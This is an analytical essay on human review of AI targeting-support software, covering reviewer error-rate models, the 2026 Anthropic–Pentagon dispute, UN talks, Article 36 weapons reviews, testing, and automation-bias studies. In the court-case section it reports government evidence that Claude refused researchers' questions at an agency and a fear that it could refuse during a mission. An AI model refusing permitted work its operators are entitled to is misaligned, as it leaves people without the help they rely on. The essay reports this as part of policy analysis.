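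Human review lowers the share of strikes that hit civilian buildings only if the officer refuses wrong plans at a higher rate than right ones. If 5 of 100 plans wrongly name civilian buildings, an officer who approves everything sends bombs to all five, as an autonomous system would. An officer who refuses ten plans at random looks more careful, but on average 4.5 of the 90 remaining strikes will hit civilian buildings, which is still 5%. A force that reports only how many plans its commanders refused therefore has not shown that they can tell wrong plans from right ones.

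Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, extends this argument in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. She distinguishes software that displays information, which leaves the officer to work out who may lawfully be targeted, from software that delivers a finished target profile. Her example is a civilian who takes part in the fighting. The civilian loses protection only while directly participating, so the officer needs to know what that person is doing now. A profile assembled from phone signals may label the person a fighter without showing their current activity.

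Villar concludes that the human approver gives these systems a legitimacy they haven't earned, because the public assumes that someone who approves a target has taken due care over it. That criticism is fair when the officer sees only a name and a score. Her claim that such systems prevent operators from understanding the context is too general, because an officer who can open the video behind a profile and has ten minutes to watch it may understand the context quite well.

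### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Villar's title refers to a 2026 dispute over the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Both prohibitions conflicted with Hegseth's January order that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next. Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove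 Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. It won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had acted illegally. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising it and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, as Huamani reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin permanently barred the department from enforcing that designation.

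Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader, and the majority held that a supplier can be a risk under it without a hostile motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The government feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission, and the majority found that fear reasonable. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge thought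 that this law also required malicious intent.

The second designation therefore remains in force. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, and it was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

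Those on Dorsey's side of the argument think the dispute was about the wrong limit. Anthropic refused to let Claude run weapons with no person involved, but that limit allowed software that proposes targets for a person to approve, as Claude reportedly did inside Maven. Villar accepts that Anthropic's limit may have ethical value but objects to the suggestion that a person's authorisation is the central safeguard.

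The Pentagon describes the terms differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that under Anthropic's terms "you can't use our software for battlefield management applications" or for weapons development. If he is right, Anthropic's restrictions did cover some decision support, and Villar's criticism is partly misplaced. But the court's opinion describes only the two prohibitions, and a working ban on battlefield management is hard to reconcile with Claude's role in Maven. Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's standard commercial terms.

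Neither side's terms dealt with whether the officer reading Claude's report could check it. "All lawful uses" leaves that to the Pentagon, and Anthropic's two prohibitions don't cover it.

### What the critics ask of states

The most sweeping demand comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that Human Rights Watch co-founded. The coalition and Human Rights Watch want states to immediately stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" and to disclose what part AI already plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states could guarantee that the systems were predictable, explainable and traceable, and that they did not use unreliable data or data gathered in violation of human rights. People would have to keep meaningful control over the systems, at a speed and scale that a human mind can handle. Human Rights Watch also wants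 victims to have access to a remedy.

"Basis" could be read broadly or narrowly. It presumably covers a program that ranks targets but not one that warns of a school inside the bomb's radius, though both affect the decision. The demand for explainable systems is also hard for large neural networks to meet, so the moratorium might never end in practice, which some of its supporters would probably accept.

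Others ask for less, and Villar says she isn't proposing a ban. Dorsey wants armed forces to build pauses into the targeting cycle at the points where someone has to make a legal decision, and to train officers on comparisons with past cases instead of numerical limits. Marijan wants officers to have the time, training and authority to challenge a recommendation, and wants states to be more open about how they test these systems. She also asks for records of who decided what, in a form that independent reviewers can use. Most of these measures would slow armed forces down, and speed is a large part of why they buy the software.

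### Where the UN talks stand

The UN has only recently taken up decision-support systems as a separate topic. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain and its implications for peace and security. Under the resolution, states, campaigners and others held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch urged governments to use the meeting to discuss how the rules on precautions apply to AI and where states might draw red lines. The exchanges could shape an agenda, but because they were informal, they could not bind anyone.

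The older and more formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They cover only autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on a binding instrument.

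The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva the following month. A clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the conference's last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes for an organisation that favours a treaty, and blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

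On 21 November the conference agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument and would recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The outcome makes little difference for decision-support systems, because even the one-year treaty that a dozen states wanted would have dealt with autonomous weapons and would probably not have covered software that makes a recommendation and waits for an officer to approve it.

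## The case for testing and legal review before a system is used

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover decision-support software, but Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I may already do so. It obliges states to check the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Those who hold the third view of human review want armed forces to rely much more on such checks. They accept that the approving commander usually can't find the error in a casualty estimate, so they argue that people have to exercise control earlier, when they choose the system, the data it uses and the conditions in which staff may rely on it.

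Testers can find faults in a model that a commander would miss. Power cuts may have made the phone-based model in Gaza undercount residents, and a commander could not have detected this from the figure alone. Testers who ran such a program on 200 buildings with known numbers of residents, some of them without power, would probably find the fault within days. They could then forbid its use during blackouts, and that rule would apply to every later strike, even when the officer approving it is tired.

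### How a weapons review works

Under *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross publishes the rule with guidance on applying it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes it as one of the few rules in the law of war that also apply in peacetime. This is useful for software because a force at peace has time to test it.

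Each state reviews its own weapons. When governments were drafting the Protocol, some proposed an international review body, but the idea did not win wide support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. Some states leave reviews to a department or to the chief lawyer of a military service. Others have a committee, usually with members from the defence ministry, the armed forces and the foreign ministry. The ICRC encourages reviewers to consult military, legal, medical and environmental experts. To review decision-support software, they would also need people who know how to test it.

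A review of a program that estimates how many people are in a building might go like this:

1. The reviewers establish what the program does, who will use it and for which decisions.
2. They look for a treaty that bans it outright, as one does for blinding lasers. No treaty bans software that estimates occupancy, so this step is short.
3. They ask whether a force using the program as intended could still obey the rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality. For a bomb, the evidence would include range tests of where it lands and what its fragments do. For the program, it would include error rates, the age and source of the data, and what the screen shows an officer.
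4. They approve the program, refuse it, or approve it with restrictions.
5. They repeat the review if the program's design or use changes.

Reviewers can restrict a system's use without banning it entirely, because the treaty covers weapons whose use would be unlawful in only some circumstances. A very large bomb, for example, may be lawful against a warship at sea but unlawful against a lorry in a crowded market. Reviewers could likewise approve the occupancy program only where the phone network is working, or forbid staff to use it as the sole evidence about a building where displaced families may be sheltering. But they can only prohibit what the law prohibits, so someone else must decide whether to buy a program that is lawful but mediocre.

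The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* recommends that legal reviews start as early as possible and use empirical data. It also reports that the ICRC is updating its 2006 guide. Many states may not conduct such reviews. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, written some time after the 2006 guide, reports that only a few countries were known to have a formal review mechanism.

*JUSTICE*, a law journal, reports that the United States has adopted review procedures although it is not a party to the Protocol, and that Israel, also not a party, has not adopted them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* considers whether customary law requires the two countries to hold reviews.

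### Does the rule cover software that only recommends?

The Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method". An autonomous weapon clearly needs a review. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) find it much less clear whether decision-support software needs one. By their account, the ICRC counts software built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and software that influences how a force uses its weapons as a method. States have not yet dealt with the question systematically.

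The ICRC's reading makes sense for a program that estimates casualties, because its output can change the hour of an attack, the fuze, and whether the plan goes to a higher level. But a weather forecast can also change the hour of an attack, and nobody wants forecasts to need legal review. States could draw a line by asking whether the force built or bought the software to help decide whom to attack or how. That test would include Maven and exclude the forecast, though people would still disagree about maps and general-purpose chatbots.

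A second difficulty is that a strike plan combines the outputs of several programs, which could each pass a review and still fail together, for example when a summary omits how uncertain a detection was. Blanchard and Bruun list three things beyond the software that affect the risk: the conditions in which people use it, its connections to other systems, and the rules on who may authorise what. In some experimental programmes the software can cue a weapon automatically for its user, which makes the same recommendation more dangerous than in an office where three people have to read it first.

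Nothing stops a state from reviewing such software while lawyers argue about the definition. The argument decides only whether it must.

### SIPRI's three options

Blanchard and Bruun also ask where governments should negotiate rules for decision-support systems, and set out three possibilities.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add them to the existing talks on autonomous weapons | Diplomats there have spent a decade on how people and machines share targeting decisions | The talks would have to cover only the few systems closest to weapons, or widen their agenda until it became superficial |
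| Start a separate process | It could cover data collection, human rights and uses outside targeting | It needs time, money and expertise, and its rules might contradict those for autonomous weapons |
| Make no special arrangement and rely on general talks about military AI | It is flexible and covers many uses | The results would probably be too general to reduce particular risks |

They don't choose between the three options, though they recommend that states consider a separate process. Separate rules for decision-support software and autonomous weapons could contradict each other. If an officer approves every recommendation, decision-support software becomes an autonomous weapon in practice, and a force could then pick whichever set of rules was more lenient.

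The first option has become less likely since their report, because the expert group set up in November 2026 will probably find autonomous weapons difficult enough on their own. The informal Geneva exchanges in June were closer to the second option. For the next few years, any review of this software will probably depend on national policy.

### Australia's policy

Australia is one of the few states to have published its policy. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) covers all AI that the department and the armed forces use, from research to retirement. It requires them to use AI lawfully, follow a set of principles, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. An "Accountable Officer" is responsible for a system at each stage of its life. That officer must document and accept the system's risks and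 limitations, and tell the next Accountable Officer about them before handing it over.

This would help because the people who know a program's faults have often moved on by the time a commander relies on it. The policy also requires "robust Test and Evaluation" and reviews after incidents, but it sets no error rates and doesn't specify what a test must include.

The Australian Department of Defence's policy is less helpful on weapons reviews. Staff must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" about AI "in a weapon system", and lawyers then decide whether and when an Article 36 review is necessary. The department defines AI broadly enough to include software that makes recommendations, so the policy's general duties apply to decision-support systems. But the passage on Article 36 doesn't mention these systems, and an official buying a program like Maven could conclude that its AI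 isn't "in a weapon system". America's Directive 3000.09 has much the same gap.

An article on The Cove calls the policy right in principle but says nobody has turned it into a standard for a commander with 90 seconds to decide. It proposes a new Article 36 review whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. The policy's provision for reviews "throughout the technology life cycle" would allow this, but the policy doesn't name an update as a reason for a review.

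### What testing would have to show for casualty estimates

A commander would learn very little from a single accuracy figure. In the invented results below, testers ran an occupancy program on 400 buildings, 100 of each of four kinds, and then counted the people inside.

| Kind of building | Average estimate | Average true number | Buildings with over 20 people but an estimate of 20 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
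| Houses | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Flats with power | 46 | 30 | 2 |
| Flats without power | 15 | 30 | 70 |
| Offices at night | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| All 400 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 73 |

The average estimate is exactly right across all 400 buildings, but it is half the true number in flats without power. If the casualty threshold is 20, almost all the dangerous mistakes are in those flats. The test report should count overestimates and underestimates separately, because overestimates can delay or prevent a useful strike, while underestimates get people killed.

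Testers could check the program without a strike by comparing its estimates of how many people are in a building with headcounts in towns at home. An ordinary town is a poor substitute for one at war. A town partly evacuated before a hurricane would be closer, since some residents stay, some families share homes and the power fails. Testing five kinds of building, by day and by night, with and without power, would cover 20 combinations. Counting people in 50 buildings for each would take 1,000 headcounts, which is a lot of work but well within the means of a large air force.

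Terrain matters mostly for the effect radii. Testers would need separate error rates for flat desert, hard soil and dense streets, and for concrete and mud-brick buildings. Only a comparison with real strikes would show whether the final casualty figures are right.

Testers should check separately how the program performs on old data. They can give it images and records from three months, one year and five years ago, and compare its output with what is at each site today. If the program misdescribes 2% of sites with the three-month data and 15% with the five-year data, the force can set an age limit beyond which the software shows no estimate. That would be safer than only displaying the data's date on the screen, where a reviewer might miss it.

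The program should also warn its users when it is operating outside the conditions it was tested in. Suppose the testers add 100 unusual cases to 1,000 ordinary ones, and the program warns about 60 of the unusual cases and 50 of the ordinary ones. An officer would see 110 warnings, of which 50 are false alarms, and get no warning about 40 cases that needed one. Making the program more sensitive would catch more of the 40 but produce more false alarms, and people who see too many alerts stop reading them. The right setting depends on how much time the officers have, so the tests need to include real staff working at a realistic pace.

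After each update, testers should rerun the same cases and compare the results one by one. For example, the old version might get 20 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one 15, but 12 of those 15 might be cases the old version got right. The new version would be better on average, but it would also make 12 mistakes that nobody on the staff has learned to look for. The force should know what those mistakes have in common before it switches versions.

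### Testing as a legal duty

Some lawyers go further and treat such tests as part of obeying the law. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the lawyer Jessica Dorsey made this argument in *Testing the Limits* in August 2026. Dorsey's objections to casualty figures would stand even if a system had a perfect test record, but she evidently thinks that armed forces should still produce one.

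Shoker and Dorsey start from the duties to verify targets, take precautions and judge proportionality. They argue that a state that relies on software for these tasks has to know whether the software can support them, which requires tests in the setting where people will use it, with the same data, screens, staff and time pressure. A state that skips these tests can't show that it is complying with the law. Shoker and Dorsey would therefore require the state to prove, before deployment, that the system can work within the law, and require companies to give states the information they need for this.

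AI companies' tests of their own models are no substitute for testing them for military use. According to Shoker and Dorsey, companies mostly compare their models with competitors' in controlled conditions, and their safety tests focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. A model can pass all of these tests without anyone checking whether it confuses a clinic with a command post. Human Rights Watch also argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that in practice they are testing it on the battlefield.

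A recent Pentagon claim shows why tests should measure accuracy as well as speed. The department told Congress that new tools, including a layer of information about civilians for Maven, had cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this, and that saving time is not the same as being accurate. If validation used to take 100 minutes and now takes three, a commander still doesn't know how many schools the staff missed before the change or how many they miss now.

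Their legal argument has a weak point, though. The law of war doesn't state how accurate a targeting aid must be, so "proof" could mean a 5% error rate or a 0.1% one. A missing test also doesn't make a particular strike unlawful, since the commander may have had other good evidence. And a rule that applied only to new software could keep a worse method in use because nobody had measured its error rate. The sensible answer is to test the new software and the existing method on the same cases.

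Test results would also make it harder for an officer to claim good faith, since someone who knows that the program undercounts during power cuts can't reasonably trust its estimate for a city without power.

Congress heard a related argument the following month. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for a hearing on 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists among the witnesses Joseph Chapa, a research fellow at the University of Massachusetts Boston's Applied Ethics Center. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered his testimony on statistical inference, failure in a given environment and later audit.

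Testing a statistical program can't prove that any one output is right, so a force also needs audits. To find out what went wrong, an auditor needs the version of the model, the data it received, the exact screen the officer saw and any changes the officer made. If the software doesn't save these at the time, the auditor may be unable to reproduce the result, especially after the supplier has replaced the model.

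### Reviewing a system and reviewing a strike

Having a legal adviser at a strike is not equivalent to a weapons review, though people sometimes cite it as if it were. Weapons reviewers examine how a system performs over many cases, months before anyone uses it, while the adviser examines one plan, often in minutes, and mostly takes the system's output as given.

The Cove describes a scenario in which an adviser has 30 seconds to respond to a recommendation that an ally's software has made with a confidence score of 0.94. It suggests five questions for the adviser to ask. One is whether the force could identify the target as lawful without the AI, and another is where the data came from and whether anyone has recently updated the model. These are good questions, but the adviser can answer the one about the data and the model only if someone has recorded that information and made it easy to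 find.

| Error | Review of the system | Legal adviser's review of the strike |
|---|---|---|
| The program underestimates occupancy during power cuts | Can find it, if the tests include power cuts | Almost never finds it, because the figure looks normal |
| Detections with a score of 0.94 are right only 60% of the time | Can find it | Can't find it without the test results |
| The plan names a working hospital as the target | Can't find it | Should find it |
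| The expected harm is excessive for a minor target | Can't find it | Can raise it with the commander |
| The folder lists a school as a barracks | Can measure how often such records are wrong, but not which ones | Finds it only by checking another source |
| Staff use the program where the reviewers forbade it | Can only set the limit | Can find it, if the adviser knows the limit |
| A family moved into the building this morning | Can't find it | Finds it only if someone is watching |

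Reviewing the system before use can't replace reviewing each strike plan, or vice versa, and some errors get past both reviews. The adviser who reviews a strike plan also needs the findings of the system's reviewers. If they forbid using the system in blackouts but the adviser never sees their report, the adviser will have no reason to object to an estimate for a city without power. The simplest remedy would be to print the restrictions and the tested error rate beside the estimate.

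### Wrong buildings, secret reviews and new versions

A system that passes a good review can still be wrong about an individual target. Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the 2026 war. Reviewers could properly approve a system with a 1% error rate, but it would get about 130 of 13,000 targets wrong, and someone would still have to find them.

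In the case of the school in Minab, the mistake apparently concerned the history of one building. The New York Times reported, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), that the school had once been part of the Iranian base next door, which US forces were attacking. A program could pass every test of its ability to recognise a military compound and still repeat an old record. Testers who checked a random sample of the target list against recent images might have found that some entries were out of date. The sample would probably have missed the school, but the finding could still have led the force to require a recheck of every old entry.

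Reviews are also hard for outsiders to judge, because states rarely publish them. A government can announce that its software has passed without revealing who tested it, on what data, or with which restrictions. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew the conditions in which a detector fails could use them to hide. But a state could still publish that a review took place, its date, the version of the software and the rules that protect civilians, and let inspectors with security clearance read the rest. The Australian Department of Defence already answers to parliamentary committees, the national auditor and, for its intelligence agencies, an inspector-general, though its policy gives none of them a specific duty to examine weapons reviews.

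The United States has fewer people left to do this work. Staff at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025, according to Pentagon figures cited by Shoker and Dorsey. Together with the proposed cut to the operational test office, this makes it unlikely that the department is preparing for more reviews.

Frequent updates may be the most serious practical problem. If a full review takes three months and the supplier releases a new model every two months, each model will be replaced before its review is finished. The Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release, and in 2026 it changed suppliers during a war. One solution is to freeze the version for the length of a campaign and let the supplier fix only urgent faults, but a newer model might be better at identifying a school.

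As a compromise, a force could rerun the standard tests after every change, which software can do overnight, and keep the full legal review for a new model, data source or use. For casualty estimates, it should probably keep the older version until the new one has passed at least the overnight tests, because the force knows where the older version goes wrong and officers who have been told can allow for it.

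## Whether reviewers notice wrong machine advice

An officer who knows that a program undercounts people during power cuts can allow for it, but officers get no such warning about most errors. People who see approval as real control expect officers to notice a fair share of the wrong recommendations anyway. Dorsey and other critics expect officers mostly to accept what the program recommends. Those who want more testing beforehand doubt that anyone could spot a bad casualty estimate from the plan alone.

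Experiments can test these predictions about behaviour. Researchers look for automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and for the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting it when it is right. Much of the research comes from medicine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reports that most studies there show better overall performance with decision aids, though the aids also introduce errors of their own.

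### A model of review

Suppose software makes 1,000 strike recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones cuts the error rate among approved strikes from 5% to about 2.2%. The table compares this reviewer with four other hypothetical reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Strikes approved | Wrong strikes approved | Error rate |
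|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Rejects a few plans at random | 5% | 5% | 950 | 47.5 | 5% |
| Distrusts the software and rejects half | 50% | 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Can often tell right from wrong | 60% | 5% | 922.5 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Goes by a misleading sign | 20% | 40% | 610 | 40 | 6.6% |

A reviewer might distrust blurred images when most of the software's mistakes come from sharp images that are years old. A reviewer who rejects half of all plans, right or wrong, halves the number of wrong strikes, but the force could get the same result by attacking half as many targets.

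If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong advice the reviewer rejects and *r* the share of right advice the reviewer rejects, then:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *w*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

The rate falls only if *w* is greater than *r*. Automation bias lowers *w* and algorithm aversion raises *r*, so either can keep the rate from falling, and one officer can have both. To get *w* above *r*, the reviewer needs information that helps distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

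Better software also makes reviewing more discouraging. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the reviewer who rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of sound ones will, on average, stop 6 wrong ones and reject 49.5 sound ones. About nine in ten of those objections are mistaken. An officer who keeps hearing that the software was right will probably object less often, and *w* will fall.

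### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) is the most direct military test of whether reviewers notice wrong machine advice. It reports a May 2025 online experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares their results with those of 702 people from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

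All participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, they did ten rounds with either ten or seven seconds to answer. The last five were harder, with one of the three features completely hidden.

In about eight of every nine rounds, the respondent answered, received advice from a supposed team member, and could then change the answer or keep it. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. They also varied whether the advice was right.

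In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), while the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Kahn and colleagues count cadets as rejecting right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, almost the same rate. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

In a second analysis, which adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates of following wrong advice are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are about double the first figures because the second analysis uses only trials in which the advice was wrong, while the first also includes trials with right advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. If about half of the advice was wrong, cadets made 20 errors in 258 of their 516 trials (7.8%) and the public made 143 in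 796 (18.0%), so the adjustments change very little. The higher figures are the ones that matter for review because they measure how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it.

The 44.4% is much harder to interpret. If half of the advice was right, 229 rejections in about 258 trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of right advice, which is hard to believe. The researchers' counting method is a likelier explanation. They define following advice as changing one's answer to match it, and they describe looking for cases where the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, would produce about 524 trials in all, almost exactly the number they counted. So the total apparently includes rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed. A cadet who sensibly kept that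 answer would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

A similar problem affects wrong advice. If a cadet has already made the same mistake as the software, the error passes without a switch and doesn't count as automation bias. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier scored rounds, about 23% of wrong recommendations would have matched their own mistakes and they would have switched to follow a further 8%, so roughly 31% would get through. They could have rejected at most 23% of the right advice, since the rest agreed with what they already thought. In the model, those rates would cut an error rate of 5% to about 2%.

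This is a respectable result for human review, and it is consistent with the argument that human approval is real control. The cadets looked at the aircraft themselves before they heard the advice, and they could compare what they saw with a guide.

It is less clear why the cadets did better than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped. Cadets did know more about AI and were warier of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the public leaned the other way. But in the adjusted analysis, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Practice scores didn't either, although the public got only 52% of practice rounds right, which is close to chance. Something else about West Point cadets may explain the gap, such as taking a military task more seriously.

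The two groups also took the test three years apart. The public took it in 2022, largely before chatbots became familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but how readily people defer to AI could still have changed in that time. The cadets were mostly about 22, volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and had never been responsible for a strike. Older officers might do better because of their experience, or worse because they have learned to rely on their staff.

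Cadets responded strongly to claims that the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was human or AI made hardly any difference. Sensible officers should give more weight to a tested adviser if the claim is true, but in the experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. A supplier's exaggerated test record could probably make such officers easier to mislead.

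The most important limit is that the accuracy results exclude the five harder rounds. One feature was hidden in those rounds, so respondents could not verify the advice, and Kahn and colleagues could not say whether following it was a bias or a reasonable guess. Excluding them is fair in a study of psychology, but they are the rounds that most resemble the position of an officer reviewing a casualty estimate. An officer who reads that three civilians are in a building has no visible feature, such as a wing tip, to check the estimate against.

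### When checking takes work

The public sample came from a larger survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), that gave the same test to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. With AI advice, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds, where they could see less, than in the easier ones. This suggests that they relied more on the advice when the task was harder.

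Following the advice would be wise if the adviser were usually right. But participants received right or wrong advice at random, so those who couldn't see the missing feature had little basis for choosing which advice to follow. An officer reviewing a casualty estimate may face the same problem, and may not realise that some necessary information is missing.

In Horowitz and Kahn's better-known finding, the chance that someone would switch answers after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a little, and 16% among those with the most. They interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI, who trust it too much until they learn its limits. This interpretation is plausible and supports teaching officers more than the basics. But the figures combine switches to right and wrong answers, so they don't show who made better decisions.

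Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from health care and from fields such as aviation. They found automation bias even when people were doing only one task, typically one that required a diagnosis and in which the machine's answer was demanding to check. Many researchers had attributed the bias to doing several things at once. Lyell and Coiera caution that the studies report bias in very different ways and that few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control group.

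*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warned people about unsafe prescriptions. The researchers made some of the warnings false and left out others. Depending on the version of the task, about 52% to 66% of participants acted on a false warning, compared with the 8% of cadets who followed wrong advice about an aircraft. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because both the people and the tasks were different. But the difference is in the direction that Lyell and Coiera's review would suggest, since the cadets could check the advice by looking at the picture in front of them, while the prescribers had to stop and look something up.

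Many people using prescribing software did not notice when its advice was wrong. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) found that fewer people opened the relevant drug reference when they had faulty software than when they had none. Those who spent less of their time on the references made more errors. The software also prevented many mistakes when its warnings were right, which is a reason to keep it. But attempts to get people to verify more had produced little success by 2017, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Instructing strike-plan reviewers to "exercise judgement" may therefore help less than intended.

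The prescribers could look up the right answer in a book, but an officer reviewing a strike plan has no reference for how many people are in a block of flats in Tehran on a given night. To check the estimate, the officer has to ask someone to watch the building, which takes hours and delays the strike. Checking therefore takes far more effort than in most of these experiments.

Wrong machine advice may not make officers any less confident. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper, describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, their confidence rose even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. According to the paper, automation bias is also worse when time is short and when the medical condition is rare. Mistaken targets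 are likewise rare in a generally accurate list.

Language models can mislead experts in the same way. The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. Reading a well-written target summary is fairly similar to reading a well-written diagnosis, though a doctor can usually examine the patient.

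### Experiments on decisions to strike

By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a detailed replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, it found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

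Yahli Shereshevsky, an Israeli legal scholar, ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), he writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but that the difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He found no evidence of automation bias and criticises lawyers for treating it as an established fact, though he stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

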